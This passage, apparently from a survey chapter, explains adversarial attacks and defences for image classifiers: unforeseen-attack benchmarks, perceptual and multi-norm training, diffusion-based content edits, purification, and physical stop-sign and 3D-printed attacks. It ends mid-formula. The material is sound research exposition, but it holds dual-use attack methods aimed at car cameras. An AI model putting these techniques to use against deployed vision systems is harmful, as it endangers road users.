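Training against rotations and shifts works quite well. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random combinations of the two for each training picture and trained on the worst. At test time, they also classified several randomly turned copies of each picture and took a vote. Accuracy under the full search rose from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. It helps that three numbers specify any rotation and shift, so a handful of random tries comes close to the worst case, but few other sets of changes are that small.

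### A benchmark of attacks that nobody trained for

Engstrom and colleagues tested one family of changes, but in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well a defence holds up against many attacks that its designers have not seen. They used 100 ImageNet categories and adversarially trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks at various strengths. The attacks included simulated fog and snow, a smooth warping of the picture and changes to the compressed JPEG file. For each attack, a score of 100 means that a network does as well as the best networks trained against that attack.

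Defenders usually choose L-infinity training. Raising its bound from 4 to 32 levels out of 255 raised the score against L-infinity attacks from 72 to 88 but lowered the average score against six other attacks from 42 to 32. A defender who ran only the usual L-infinity test would have seen steady progress while the network got worse against nearly all other attacks. L2 training did better, with an average of about 51, compared with 14 for an undefended network.

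Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper under the same title in 2023 and enlarged the collection to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. In each, a program produces the altered picture from the original and a list of hidden numbers, and the attack searches for the numbers that do the most damage. In the snow attack, these numbers set the intensity of each snowflake. The attack limits the size of the hidden numbers, not the resulting change in the pixels. In the paper's 2019 version, light snow with flakes chosen by the search did more harm than heavy random snow.

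The main score is a network's average accuracy over eight of the attacks at medium strength, with full white-box access. A selection of the ImageNet results:

| Network and training | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity attack at 4/255 | Average over the eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
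| ResNet-50, L2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

ResNet-50 is an older, fairly small design, and the last three are newer and larger. Accuracy on individual attacks varies widely around the average. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt got 47.9% right under an attack that overlays wood-like rings, but only 2.5% under one that scatters coloured polygons over the picture. Paid workers, choosing from a list of labels, still got 93.0% of the polygon pictures right. They averaged 91.2% across all eight attacks, against 95.4% on unaltered pictures, so the attacks mostly leave the right answer intact. The exception is a "glitch" effect, where they got 80.2% and rejected many pictures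 as too corrupted.

DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabeled pictures, scored 15.3% against a standard gradient attack inside the norm ball. Its score fell to 0.0% when Kaufmann and colleagues switched to AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. The eight benchmark attacks use the same kind of gradient search as the weaker test, so DINOv2's 27.7% on them may also be too high.

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks with random hidden numbers instead of searching for harmful ones, which is closer to ordinary bad weather or a faulty camera. The ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy, the L2-trained one 43.2% and the L-infinity-trained one 40.6%. Much of the gap arises because adversarially trained networks are less accurate on any picture. The gap is still a real disadvantage for a car, which is far more likely to meet real snow than snow optimised to fool it.

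Recent work finds that robustness can drop even when only the norm changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, under several norms. On average, a model's result under its weakest norm was 23.5 percentage points below its L-infinity result. Models trained for L-infinity were consistently weakest against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes and so allow large changes to a few pixels.

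### What the norm ball is still good for

Supporters of norm-ball testing can reasonably answer part of this criticism by arguing that a defence should pass this test before researchers try harder ones. If the attacker's set T contains the norm ball, accuracy against the attacker can be no higher than accuracy inside the ball, so a network with 0% accuracy inside the ball also has 0% against the attacker. Testing inside the ball is also easy and needs no human judges. Researchers broke most of the early defences even on this well-defined problem, and those defences seem unlikely to have held up against attackers with fewer restrictions.

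That argument is convincing for an attacker who edits image files, but weaker for one with paint or a projector. Such an attacker can make large changes to one object but can't adjust every pixel of a camera's picture by 4 levels. The changes available to this attacker don't include the whole ball, so the ceiling doesn't apply. The ConvNeXt-V2-large in the table had 0% accuracy inside the ball but averaged 19.2% on the eight other attacks, close to the average for the smaller ConvNeXt with adversarial training.

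Some robustness to small pixel changes does carry over to other attacks. In the table, L2 training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 1.6% to 13.9%, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones inside the norm ball also tended to do better outside it. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with abstract patterns, raised an L-infinity-trained network from 41.4% to 47.4% and also improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which considers 21 attacks, found that training against norm-bounded attacks helps against most "semantic" ones, its term for changes such as altered colours or weather, but that training on most semantic attacks tends to weaken a network inside the norm ball.

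How much robustness to small pixel changes carries over to other attacks depends on the kind of change. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against pixel changes within an L-infinity bound of 8/255. Its accuracy under a mild recolouring attack was 54.5%, compared with 0.4% after ordinary training. Under an attack that slightly bends the picture, its accuracy was 4.8%, compared with zero. A mild recolouring makes quite small pixel changes, which may be why the training helped so much there. The bending attack moves edges, and the pixels along a moved edge can change a lot.

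### A distance closer to human vision

If the norm is the wrong ruler, a defender can look for a better one. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares how a neural network processes two pictures. It works as follows:

1. Feed both pictures through an image classifier and record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next.
2. Rescale the activations so that no layer dominates because of its size, and join them into one long list φ(x) for each picture.
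3. Take the straight-line distance between the two lists, d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

To test whether LPIPS distance matches human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers two pictures for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the pictures were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of "different" answers correlated strongly with LPIPS distance (r = 0.94) and less strongly with L2 distance. When people notice noise, recolouring and bending about equally often, the changes have similar LPIPS distances but very different norms. A single LPIPS bound can therefore cover all three, while a norm bound would have to be very large to do so.

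Perceptual adversarial training replaces the norm bound of ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS bound. The test used 100 ImageNet categories and five attacks: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, bending and recolouring. A picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The perceptually trained network scored 32.5%, against 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training, although it had trained on none of the five attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network.

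Laidlaw and colleagues then attacked their own defence. Their strongest attack searches directly for pictures within the LPIPS bound, using a second network to measure the distance. It cut the accuracy of the best ImageNet network to 2.4% and of the best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8%, with changes that people noticed about as often as those of the five other attacks. Training had used a faster, cruder version of this search, so the networks had not learned from the worst pictures within the bound. The 32.5% is a gain against the five attacks, but it is weak evidence of how well the defence would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

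The perceptual distance LPIPS can also be attacked, since it is a neural network too. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaced it with a version hardened against adversarial examples and used that version to limit new attacks. Perceptually trained networks had held up fairly well under attacks limited by the original LPIPS, but were highly vulnerable to the new ones. Bounds under two different distances are hard to compare, so part of the drop may be because the new limit allowed more images. Tramèr and colleagues' proof applies here as well, and implies that a distance that never misjudged which pictures share a label would already be a perfect classifier.

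Perceptual training helped only slightly on the benchmark of unforeseen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 26.2% for it on 100 ImageNet categories. Their paper gives two figures for the best norm-trained network, 22.6% and 25.0%, so the gain was either 3.6 or 1.2 points. Perceptual training combined with a penalty on unstable high-level features, a method from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, averaged 29.5%.

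More importantly for cars, Laidlaw and colleagues say that perceptual training is meant to defend against changes people can't see, and they exclude visible patches from their threat model. A sticker on a stop sign is visible, so even a perfect version of this defence could fail against it.

### Training on several attacks at once

A defender can also name more sets and train on all of them. At each training step, the defender can pick one attack at random, average the losses from all the attacks, or use only the attack that currently does the most damage. Laidlaw and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, again counting a picture as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack. Accuracy was 0.7% with random choice, 14.7% with averaging and 21.4% with the most damaging attack. Averaging and using the most damaging attack both multiply the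 training time by the number of attacks.

Training against a wider range of attacks gave weaker protection against L-infinity changes. The network trained on the most damaging attack had 25.7% accuracy under these changes, compared with 49.0% for a network trained on them alone. The perceptual attack, which was not on the training list, reduced its accuracy to 1.1%. Kang and colleagues also found little benefit in combining norms. Training on L-infinity and L2 together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the average score on unforeseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9.

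More elaborate methods do better. Meta noise generation trains a second network to produce training noise for several norms at once. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark it averaged 51.1%, against 39.8% for L-infinity training. *S2O* (2026) added a new penalty on the network's weights to an existing method for three norms and reached the best published accuracy under all three together. The wider of its two sets of bounds was 8/255 for L-infinity, 1.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The brightness example exceeds all three of even these wider bounds. Adding 20 levels to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture gives an L-infinity size of 20/255, an L2 size of about 4.3 and an L1 size of about 241.

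Defending against both norm-bounded attacks and colour changes is harder than defending against several norms. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) compared methods on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. RAMP, a method that balances several norms, kept 25.5% accuracy under an L-infinity attack but only 2.9% under a colour attack. Meta noise generation kept only 4.7% under the L-infinity attack but 30.3% under the colour attack.

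Xie and colleagues explain the conflict with the gradient g, which measures how strongly the loss reacts to each pixel. A network resists small arbitrary changes if its gradient is short, and it ignores colour if its gradient has no component along any colour direction. But it also has to react to whatever distinguishes the categories, which is partly colour. Suppose this useful evidence points in a direction u of length 1, with a colour component of 0.8 and a non-colour component of 0.6, and that g · u must be at least 1. The shortest possible gradient then has length 1. If the gradient may not use colour, the whole reaction has to come from the 0.6 component, so the shortest gradient has length 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Ignoring colour has made the network two thirds more sensitive to small pixel changes. This argument holds only for very small changes and under some assumptions about the task,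 but it fits the results.

Xie and colleagues' own method, TaFD, avoids the conflict by training a separate part of the network for each type of attack. A small classifier predicts the type from the picture's frequencies and sends the picture to the matching part. It is usually right, because norm-bounded noise consists mostly of fine detail, while colour attacks shift large areas evenly. The abrupt switch between parts blocks ordinary gradients, which had made earlier defences look stronger than they were, so Xie and colleagues let their test attacks approximate the gradient through it. TaFD's accuracy was 13.6% under the L-infinity attack and 37.4% under the colour attack. This is more balanced than its rivals' results, though the L-infinity figure is still only about half of RAMP's. TaFD also builds its types from known attacks, so a new kind of attack may well be sent to the wrong part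 of the network.

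## Editing an image's content: colour, texture, shape and generated pictures

Content-based edits change features that people see but rarely need to identify an object, such as the colour of a wall or the pattern on a balloon. The earliest attacks changed one property at a time. Later ones use a generative model, a program trained to produce new pictures, and can change colour, texture and shape together. The wider range of changes lets the pictures fool more networks, but makes it less certain that they still show the original subject.

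### Recolouring, retexturing and bending

One of the simplest colour attacks, which Hosseini and Poovendran published in 2018, describes every pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness. It keeps the brightness fixed and shifts the hue and saturation until the classifier makes a mistake. A green lizard may turn purple, but it keeps its edges and shading because the brightness does not change.

Later attacks choose colours more carefully. Natural Color Fool divides the picture into regions, such as sky and wall, and recolours each one with colours that similar regions have in a large photo collection. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2020), by Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, introduced two attacks, cAdv and tAdv. cAdv uses a colourisation model, which fills in a picture's colours from a few hints, and searches for hints that mislead the classifier. tAdv changes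 the picture's texture. Bending attacks such as ADef keep the colours but move the pixels slightly, so straight lines become a little wavy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, compared these methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They made the altered pictures on one network, the substitute, and then tested them on nine others. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, bending fooled ResNet-50 itself on 55.7% of pictures, and the other four attacks fooled it on 88% or more. The average error rates on the nine other networks were much lower:

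- 9.1% for bending
- 26.0% for tAdv
- 32.0% for cAdv
- 36.4% for the hue and saturation shift
- 41.9% for Natural Color Fool

The same nine networks misclassify 6.8% of the unaltered photographs, and these errors count towards an attack's success rate, so bending hardly transfers. Texture changes fooled ResNet-50 99.0% of the time but transferred worse than the crude hue shift. A texture tuned to one network seems to exploit that network's peculiarities, while an unusual colour is difficult for many networks.

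### Searching a generator's codes

A generative network G turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into a picture. Many such networks also take a category y, so that G(z, y) is, for example, a new picture of a mushroom. Song and colleagues, whose definition of unrestricted adversarial examples appeared earlier, used such a network in 2018 and searched for the code with the highest loss:

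maximise L(f(G(z, y)), y) over all codes z

Here f is the target classifier. The attack has no original photograph to stay close to, so it relies on the generator to produce an image of the category it was given.

*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) explains why that reliance is risky. Training covers only random codes, so a code found by a search may produce a distorted picture. Also, if the attacker wants the classifier to answer "8", the easiest picture for the search to find may be one that really does show an 8. Dai and colleagues call this a flipped label, and it would explain why Song and colleagues' workers rejected so many of the pictures meant as a 1.

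Dai and colleagues repeated the attack on ImageNet with BigGAN, a larger generator. ResNet-50 misclassified 96.8% of the pictures, but the generator's precision, the share of its pictures that resemble real ones, fell from 0.95 to 0.81. Dai and colleagues attribute the drop to distorted pictures and flipped labels, neither of which should count as a successful attack.

### Moving a photograph through a diffusion model

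Most recent attacks use a diffusion model instead. In training, software adds noise to photographs in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to predict the noise so it can be removed. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, which most of these attacks use, does this on a compressed version of the picture, guided by a text description. A decoder then expands the result to full size.

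Chen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion to edit an existing photograph. Their method, Adversarial Content Attack or ACA, works as follows:

1. A captioning program describes the photograph. The attack then runs the denoising steps backwards, which turns the photograph into a noise-like code z_T. Small errors build up along the way, so the attack adjusts an auxiliary text input at every step until the model can rebuild the photograph from the code.
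2. It adds a change δ to the code, runs all 50 denoising steps and feeds the resulting picture to a classifier.
3. It adjusts δ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, cuts it back to a maximum size κ (kappa) if necessary, and returns to step 2, for ten rounds in total.
4. It decodes the final code into the adversarial picture.

Leaving out the compression, the objective is

maximise L(F(x̄), y) − β · MSE(x̄, x) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ κ, where x̄ = Ω(z_T + δ)

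F is the classifier, x is the photograph, y is its correct label and Ω is the complete denoising process. MSE is the mean squared difference between the new picture and the original, and β is its weight.

Three things replace the norm bound on pixels. The first is a norm bound on the code, κ, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, while the numbers in such a code typically range from about −2 to 2. The second is the MSE penalty, which discourages large changes to the picture without forbidding them. The third is the assumption that a model trained on millions of photographs will turn a slightly altered code into another natural-looking picture. The paper's formula also includes the condition that x̄ "is natural", but no step of the algorithm checks it.

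The gradient in step 3 is a practical problem, because computing it through 50 denoising steps takes too much memory. The code after t steps of noising is related to the clean one by

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is the noise and α_t shrinks as t grows. If ε stays fixed, a small change in z_t changes z₀ by 1/√α_t times as much, or about 14.6 times at the noisiest step. The attack therefore replaces the whole chain of derivatives with a constant. This is a crude approximation, since the model's estimate of the noise does depend on the code. The exact constant doesn't matter, because the attack rescales the gradient and uses only its sign. In effect, the method assumes that raising a number in the noisy code raises the same number in the clean one.

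With ResNet-50 as the substitute, ACA's average error rate on the nine other networks was 59.5%, compared with 41.9% for Natural Color Fool. Most of the gain came on networks very different from ResNet-50. ACA reached 51.9% on Swin-B, a transformer, compared with 19.8% for Natural Color Fool, but the two were about equal on MobileNet-V2, a small convolutional network. Rebuilding the photographs without any attack raised the error rate only from 6.8% to 7.4% across all ten networks, so the conversion to a code accounts for little of the error rate under attack. ACA takes about two minutes per picture on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with ten seconds for Natural Color Fool.

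Chen and colleagues explain the even transfer by saying that ACA finds natural pictures that are hard for every network design. Another possible explanation is that the attack changes the subject of some pictures, so every good classifier disagrees with their old labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the main object sometimes changes, and suspect that poor captions are the cause.

### Holding the picture still

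Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) present DiffAttack in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*. The attack alters a picture's latent code, with added components to preserve the picture's structure. It also tries to draw the diffusion model's attention away from the object, on the theory that the same change will draw a classifier's attention away too. *SCA* (2024) changes how the picture is converted into a latent code, so that the picture's meaning stays fixed during the search.

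A more thorough approach is that of Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. Preference alignment normally means adjusting an image generator towards pictures that people like. Here the preferences are the attacker's, who wants a picture that looks like the original and also fools the classifier. Optimising both at once goes badly, because the quickest way to fool the classifier is to ruin the picture. Jiang and colleagues therefore separate the two:

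1. They train a small set of extra weights until the diffusion model reproduces this one photograph even from a disturbed code.
2. They then search for a harmful change to the code. They also steer the last ten denoising steps, and they average the gradient over partly denoised versions of the picture so that the result depends less on the substitute network.

On the same photographs and networks as before, with ResNet-50 as the substitute, the average error rate on the other networks rose to 88.0%. The pictures were also closer to the originals, with an average LPIPS (perceptual distance) of 0.23, against 0.37 for ACA. A variant that changes the numerical form of the text description instead of the picture's code reached an error rate of 62.1% at a distance of 0.09. Part of the improvement comes from computing the gradient properly, as the error rate is 75.3% when ACA's constant is used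 instead.

The bound on the code was 0.4, four times ACA's, yet the pictures stayed closer to the originals. A limit on the size of δ is therefore a poor guide to how much the picture changes, since the same δ that barely alters one model's output can turn another's into a different scene.

Robust training still made some difference. Jiang and colleagues tested their attack on twelve defended networks, using ViT-B as the substitute model. On eleven of them, it caused error rates of 71% to 76% and did better than ACA. On the other, an adversarially trained vision transformer, it caused an error rate of 42.1%, compared with 51.1% for ACA.

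### Steering the sampling process

ACA starts from a photograph and searches for a better code. AdvDiff starts from random noise and interferes while the picture is taking shape. After each ordinary denoising step towards a picture of category y, it adds a small push towards the wrong label y_a:

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + σ_t² · s · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x_{t−1})

Here p_f is the probability that the target classifier assigns to the wrong label, σ_t is the noise level at that step and s sets the strength of the push. Once the picture is finished, the attack uses the classifier's output to adjust the starting noise and runs again. Dai and colleagues argue that many weak pushes disturb the model less than one strong change to a code, and that flipped labels should therefore be rare.

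AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50, the network that supplied the gradients, 99.8% of the time and took about nine seconds per picture. Fréchet inception distance compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. AdvDiff scored 16.2, against 12.3 for the same generator without an attack. The attack transferred poorly to other networks, with error rates of 15% to 21% on ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and ViT-B. A version that accepts any wrong label raised those rates to 36–52%, but it also raised the distance to 22.8.

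In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for the weak transfer. When they generated the same picture with and without this kind of guidance, the two versions looked almost identical. The guidance had added a small pixel perturbation of the traditional kind, but to a generated picture instead of a photograph. An attack with no formal norm bound can therefore still produce a change small enough to satisfy one.

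NatADiff tries to make visible changes instead. It averages the classifier's response over several transformed copies of the picture, since small perturbations often stop working when someone crops or rotates the image. It also uses text prompts to pull the picture towards a mixture of two categories. Suppose the true category is "burger" and the wrong one "banana". At each step, the model's noise estimate becomes

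ε̂ = ε + (1 − μ) · ω · v₁ + μ · ρ · v₂

where ε is the estimate without any prompt, v₁ is the direction given by "burger", v₂ is the direction given by "banana and burger", and ω and ρ are fixed strengths. The number μ (mu) sets how much of the mixture goes in. Collins and colleagues based this on ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong, which often contain something typical of the wrong category. A network that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail on a photograph of a shark lying on sand.

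Each experiment produced 2,000 pictures. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the average error rate on eight other networks was 64% for NatADiff when it aimed at the most similar wrong category, 50% for ACA, 42% for DiffAttack and 39% for AdvDiff-style guidance. Projected gradient descent, the standard norm-bounded attack, raised the error rate only to 7%, from 6% for unaltered photographs. The two adversarially trained networks in the test did not resist NatADiff noticeably better than the others.

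These figures probably overstate the effect of guidance. When AdvDiff-style guidance aimed at random wrong labels, the error rate on other networks was 31% with ResNet-50 as the substitute and 34% with either Inception-v3 or a large vision transformer. Three such different networks are unlikely to produce attacks that transfer almost equally well. A simpler explanation for much of this error is that classifiers often give generated pictures a label that doesn't match the prompt, even without guidance, because the picture shows something else or its style is unfamiliar. The 6% baseline doesn't correct for this because it comes from photographs, so a fair comparison would use unguided pictures from the same generator.

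Some methods combine guidance with a real photograph. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses a map of the regions that matter most for recognition and blends the photograph back in at each step. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) similarly makes most of its changes outside the important regions. It reports success rates near 100% against the most robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard.

Guidance can also work with pictures other than photographs. A LiDAR scan can be stored as a range image, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour, and a diffusion model can learn to generate these images too.

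### Attacks that only see the answers

All the attacks so far need gradients from the target or a substitute. An attacker can instead submit pictures to the target and use its answers to direct the search. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an early method of this kind that needed hundreds of thousands of queries per picture. Latent-HSJA, which searches the codes of a generative network and uses only the target's final label, needs fewer than 20,000 to produce a chosen wrong label. But it works only for the kind of picture its generator can draw, such as faces, and it can't reproduce the original exactly. The 2026 paper's own method is meant to fix both problems by enlarging the search space and correcting for the generator's reconstruction errors.

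An attacker can realistically make even 20,000 queries only with a copy of the target or unlimited access to an online service. They cannot collect answers from a passing car in this way.

### Do the pictures still show the same thing?

Song et al. and Kaufmann et al. both had people label their pictures. Researchers studying diffusion attacks have more often relied on automated quality scores.

Chen and colleagues used scores that estimate how good a picture looks without comparing it to an original. On one of them, ACA's pictures averaged 5.54 and the unaltered photographs 5.15. Chen and colleagues point out that these scores are trained on collections that include retouched photographs, which raises the scores of pictures that look retouched. A measure that rates altered pictures above real ones can't establish that nobody will notice the alteration, or that a picture of a hot-air balloon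 still shows one.

Fazlija and colleagues compared such scores with ratings from the 346 people in their study. The table gives their results for six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Ratings run from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Rating of altered pictures | Rating of real photographs | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
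| SemAdv | Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1,329 |
| cAdv | Colourisation model | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 548 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours chosen by region | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion code | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 |
| AdvPP | Sampling near the original | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1,865 |
| ACA | Diffusion code | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 |

Natural Color Fool succeeded most often, but people found its pictures the least convincing. Measured by Fréchet distance, its pictures were by far the closest to real photographs, while those of AdvPP, which people rated best, were the furthest away. Sample size may explain part of this disagreement, because the distance tends to be too high for small collections, and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful pictures, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool.

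A second comparison avoids that problem by scoring each picture separately. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original. Even the best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings, and its correlation was close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the pictures. It recognised 95% of Natural Color Fool's pictures as modified but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. Newer models may do better, but researchers most need an AI judge to catch the subtlest alterations, and GPT-4o often missed those.

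Fazlija and colleagues describe many of ACA's pictures as new images that only vaguely resemble the original, often with an abstract-looking main object. This fits the suspicion that some no longer show their original subject. But the study tested whether pictures looked modified, not what they showed, so it can't confirm the suspicion or rule it out.

It is possible to work out how much lost labels could matter. Suppose an attack has a reported success rate S, and a share a of its pictures no longer show the original subject. If the classifier disagrees with the old label on all of those, the success rate on the remaining valid pictures is

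(S − a) / (1 − a)

If 10% of ACA's pictures had lost their subject, its true figure would be 55% instead of 59.5%. If 20% had, it would be 49%. ACA's lead over Natural Color Fool would disappear only if about 30% of ACA's pictures had lost their subject and none of Natural Color Fool's had. That seems a lot, so ACA's advantage is probably real but smaller than reported.

Ambiguous pictures are harder to count than plainly wrong ones. According to the AdvDiffuser paper, attacks on latent codes often leave pictures "semantically vague". NatADiff mixes two categories on purpose, and Collins and colleagues kept μ at 0.2 because higher values sometimes added the wrong object to the picture. If a picture shows a burger beside a banana, both labels are defensible, so a classifier that outputs "banana" has made no serious mistake. Targeting the most similar category creates a different problem. ImageNet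 contains many dog breeds, so the attack may only make a classifier confuse two similar ones. Most people couldn't tell them apart either, and the confusion would be harmless in a self-driving car.

Poor image quality can inflate an attack's success rate. In one experiment, Collins and colleagues aimed at random categories and used a large vision transformer as the substitute. NatADiff's average success rate over all nine networks, including the substitute, was 73%, its highest in any experiment, but its image-quality scores were the worst of any method tested. They attribute part of the high rate to visible artefacts in the pictures.

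The choice of starting pictures also matters. DiffAttack succeeded 45.2% of the time against a robust network in Fazlija and colleagues' study, but 88.4% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Dai and colleagues' tests. The first study used only photographs of a single object that the network had classified correctly with high confidence, while the second started from generated pictures. The two robust networks may also have differed. A success rate for a content-based attack therefore means little unless the reader knows how researchers chose the pictures.

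### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models can also defend classifiers. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which cleans every picture before the classifier receives it. It adds enough noise to drown out a small adversarial perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and restore a natural-looking picture. Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, and too much destroys details of the object.

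The method works well against small pixel changes. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the norm-bounded AutoAttack fooled an unprotected ResNet-50 95.1% of the time and one protected by purification 22.2% of the time. A content-based edit should be harder to remove. If someone has turned a whole wall blue, the noise doesn't hide the blue, and the diffusion model is unlikely to restore the original colour because blue walls are natural.

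Chen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested this with pictures made on a vision transformer. The target was an Inception network with adversarial training, with and without purification:

| Pictures | Errors without purification | Errors with purification |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| cAdv | 19.9% | 32.9% |
| Natural Color Fool | 27.4% | 39.6% |
| ACA | 59.8% | 63.7% |
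| Preference alignment (Jiang and colleagues) | 72.5% | 71.2% |

Purification barely changed the errors under the preference-alignment attack and increased them under all the others. Much of the increase comes from the damage purification does to any picture, as the first row shows.

Purification worked better in Dai and colleagues' tests, where it reduced AdvDiff's success rate from 99.8% to 41.6% and DiffAttack's from 92.8% to 30.6%. But those attacks used the target network's own gradients, so the pictures could contain fine detail that worked only on that network, and purification removes such detail. Pictures that fool an unfamiliar network depend less on it, which probably explains why purification did so little in the table. The drops in success rate also agree with Collins and colleagues' finding that guided pictures can contain ordinary small perturbations. The version of AdvDiff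 that accepts any wrong label, which transfers better, still succeeded 75.2% of the time after purification.

None of these attacks took the purifier into account. An attacker who knows about it could include it in the search, and attacks adapted in this way have broken many earlier defences. The defender also has to purify every picture, attacked or not, and in Chen and colleagues' test purification more than doubled the error rate on unaltered photographs.

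## Physical objects and light that fool cameras

The edited pictures in the last section went to the classifier as image files. To mislead a car's camera, an attacker has to change something in front of it and has no control over how the camera records the change. But the change can be large and plainly visible, because nobody compares the street with an original. One altered object can also affect every car that passes.

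Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, explain why a physical attack is harder than a digital one. The distance and angle to a road sign change as a car approaches, and so does the light. A sticker that covers 30 by 30 pixels of the picture from 5 metres away covers only 5 by 5 from 30 metres, so much of its detail is lost. An attacker can alter the sign but not the background behind it. Printers can't reproduce every colour exactly, and a camera may not register very faint changes.

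### Expectation over transformation

Adversarial photographs printed on paper could fool a classifier through a phone camera as early as 2016, but only when the camera faced them almost straight on. Small changes of angle or lighting usually broke the attack. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by searching for one pattern that works on average over many viewing conditions. They called the method expectation over transformation, and most later physical attacks build on it. The objective is

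maximise E[ log P(y′ | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] over all x′, with t drawn at random from T

Here x is the original object's colouring, x′ is the altered colouring and y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants. T is a collection of viewing conditions with a probability for each, and t is one condition drawn from it, such as "from the left, 3 metres away, in dim light". t(x′) is the picture the classifier would receive under that condition, and E is the average over many draws. The second term keeps the altered object similar to the original. In that term, d measures how different the two look, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts.

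The search repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of random viewing conditions and compute the picture of the object under each.
2. Use the classifier's gradients to find the change in colouring that most improves the average over the batch.
3. Change the colouring slightly in that direction, then draw new conditions.

Step 2 works for solid objects because, for any fixed view, each pixel is a weighted sum of the colors at points on the object's surface, plus a constant. The gradient can therefore pass from the pixels back to those colors.

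Using the logarithm steers the search towards patterns that work from every angle rather than patterns that work very well from only one. Suppose pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while pattern B gives it 0.6 from both. The average logarithm is about −2.3 for A and −0.5 for B, so the search chooses B.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on 200 combinations of a simulated 3D object and a randomly chosen wrong label. On average, an ImageNet classifier gave the chosen label in 83.4% of views. They then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled a toy turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and correctly in ten. It had labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every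 time.

A wider range of conditions in T generally requires a larger change to the object. The search also accounts only for the conditions included in T, which approximate the real world. The approximation was good enough in these experiments, though the attack had full access to the classifier.

### Stickers and posters on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues developed a similar idea at the same time and applied it to stop signs. They averaged over real photographs of signs as well as computed variations, since they suspected that computed ones miss subtle physical effects. Their search looks for a colour change δ that solves

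minimise λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y′) ]

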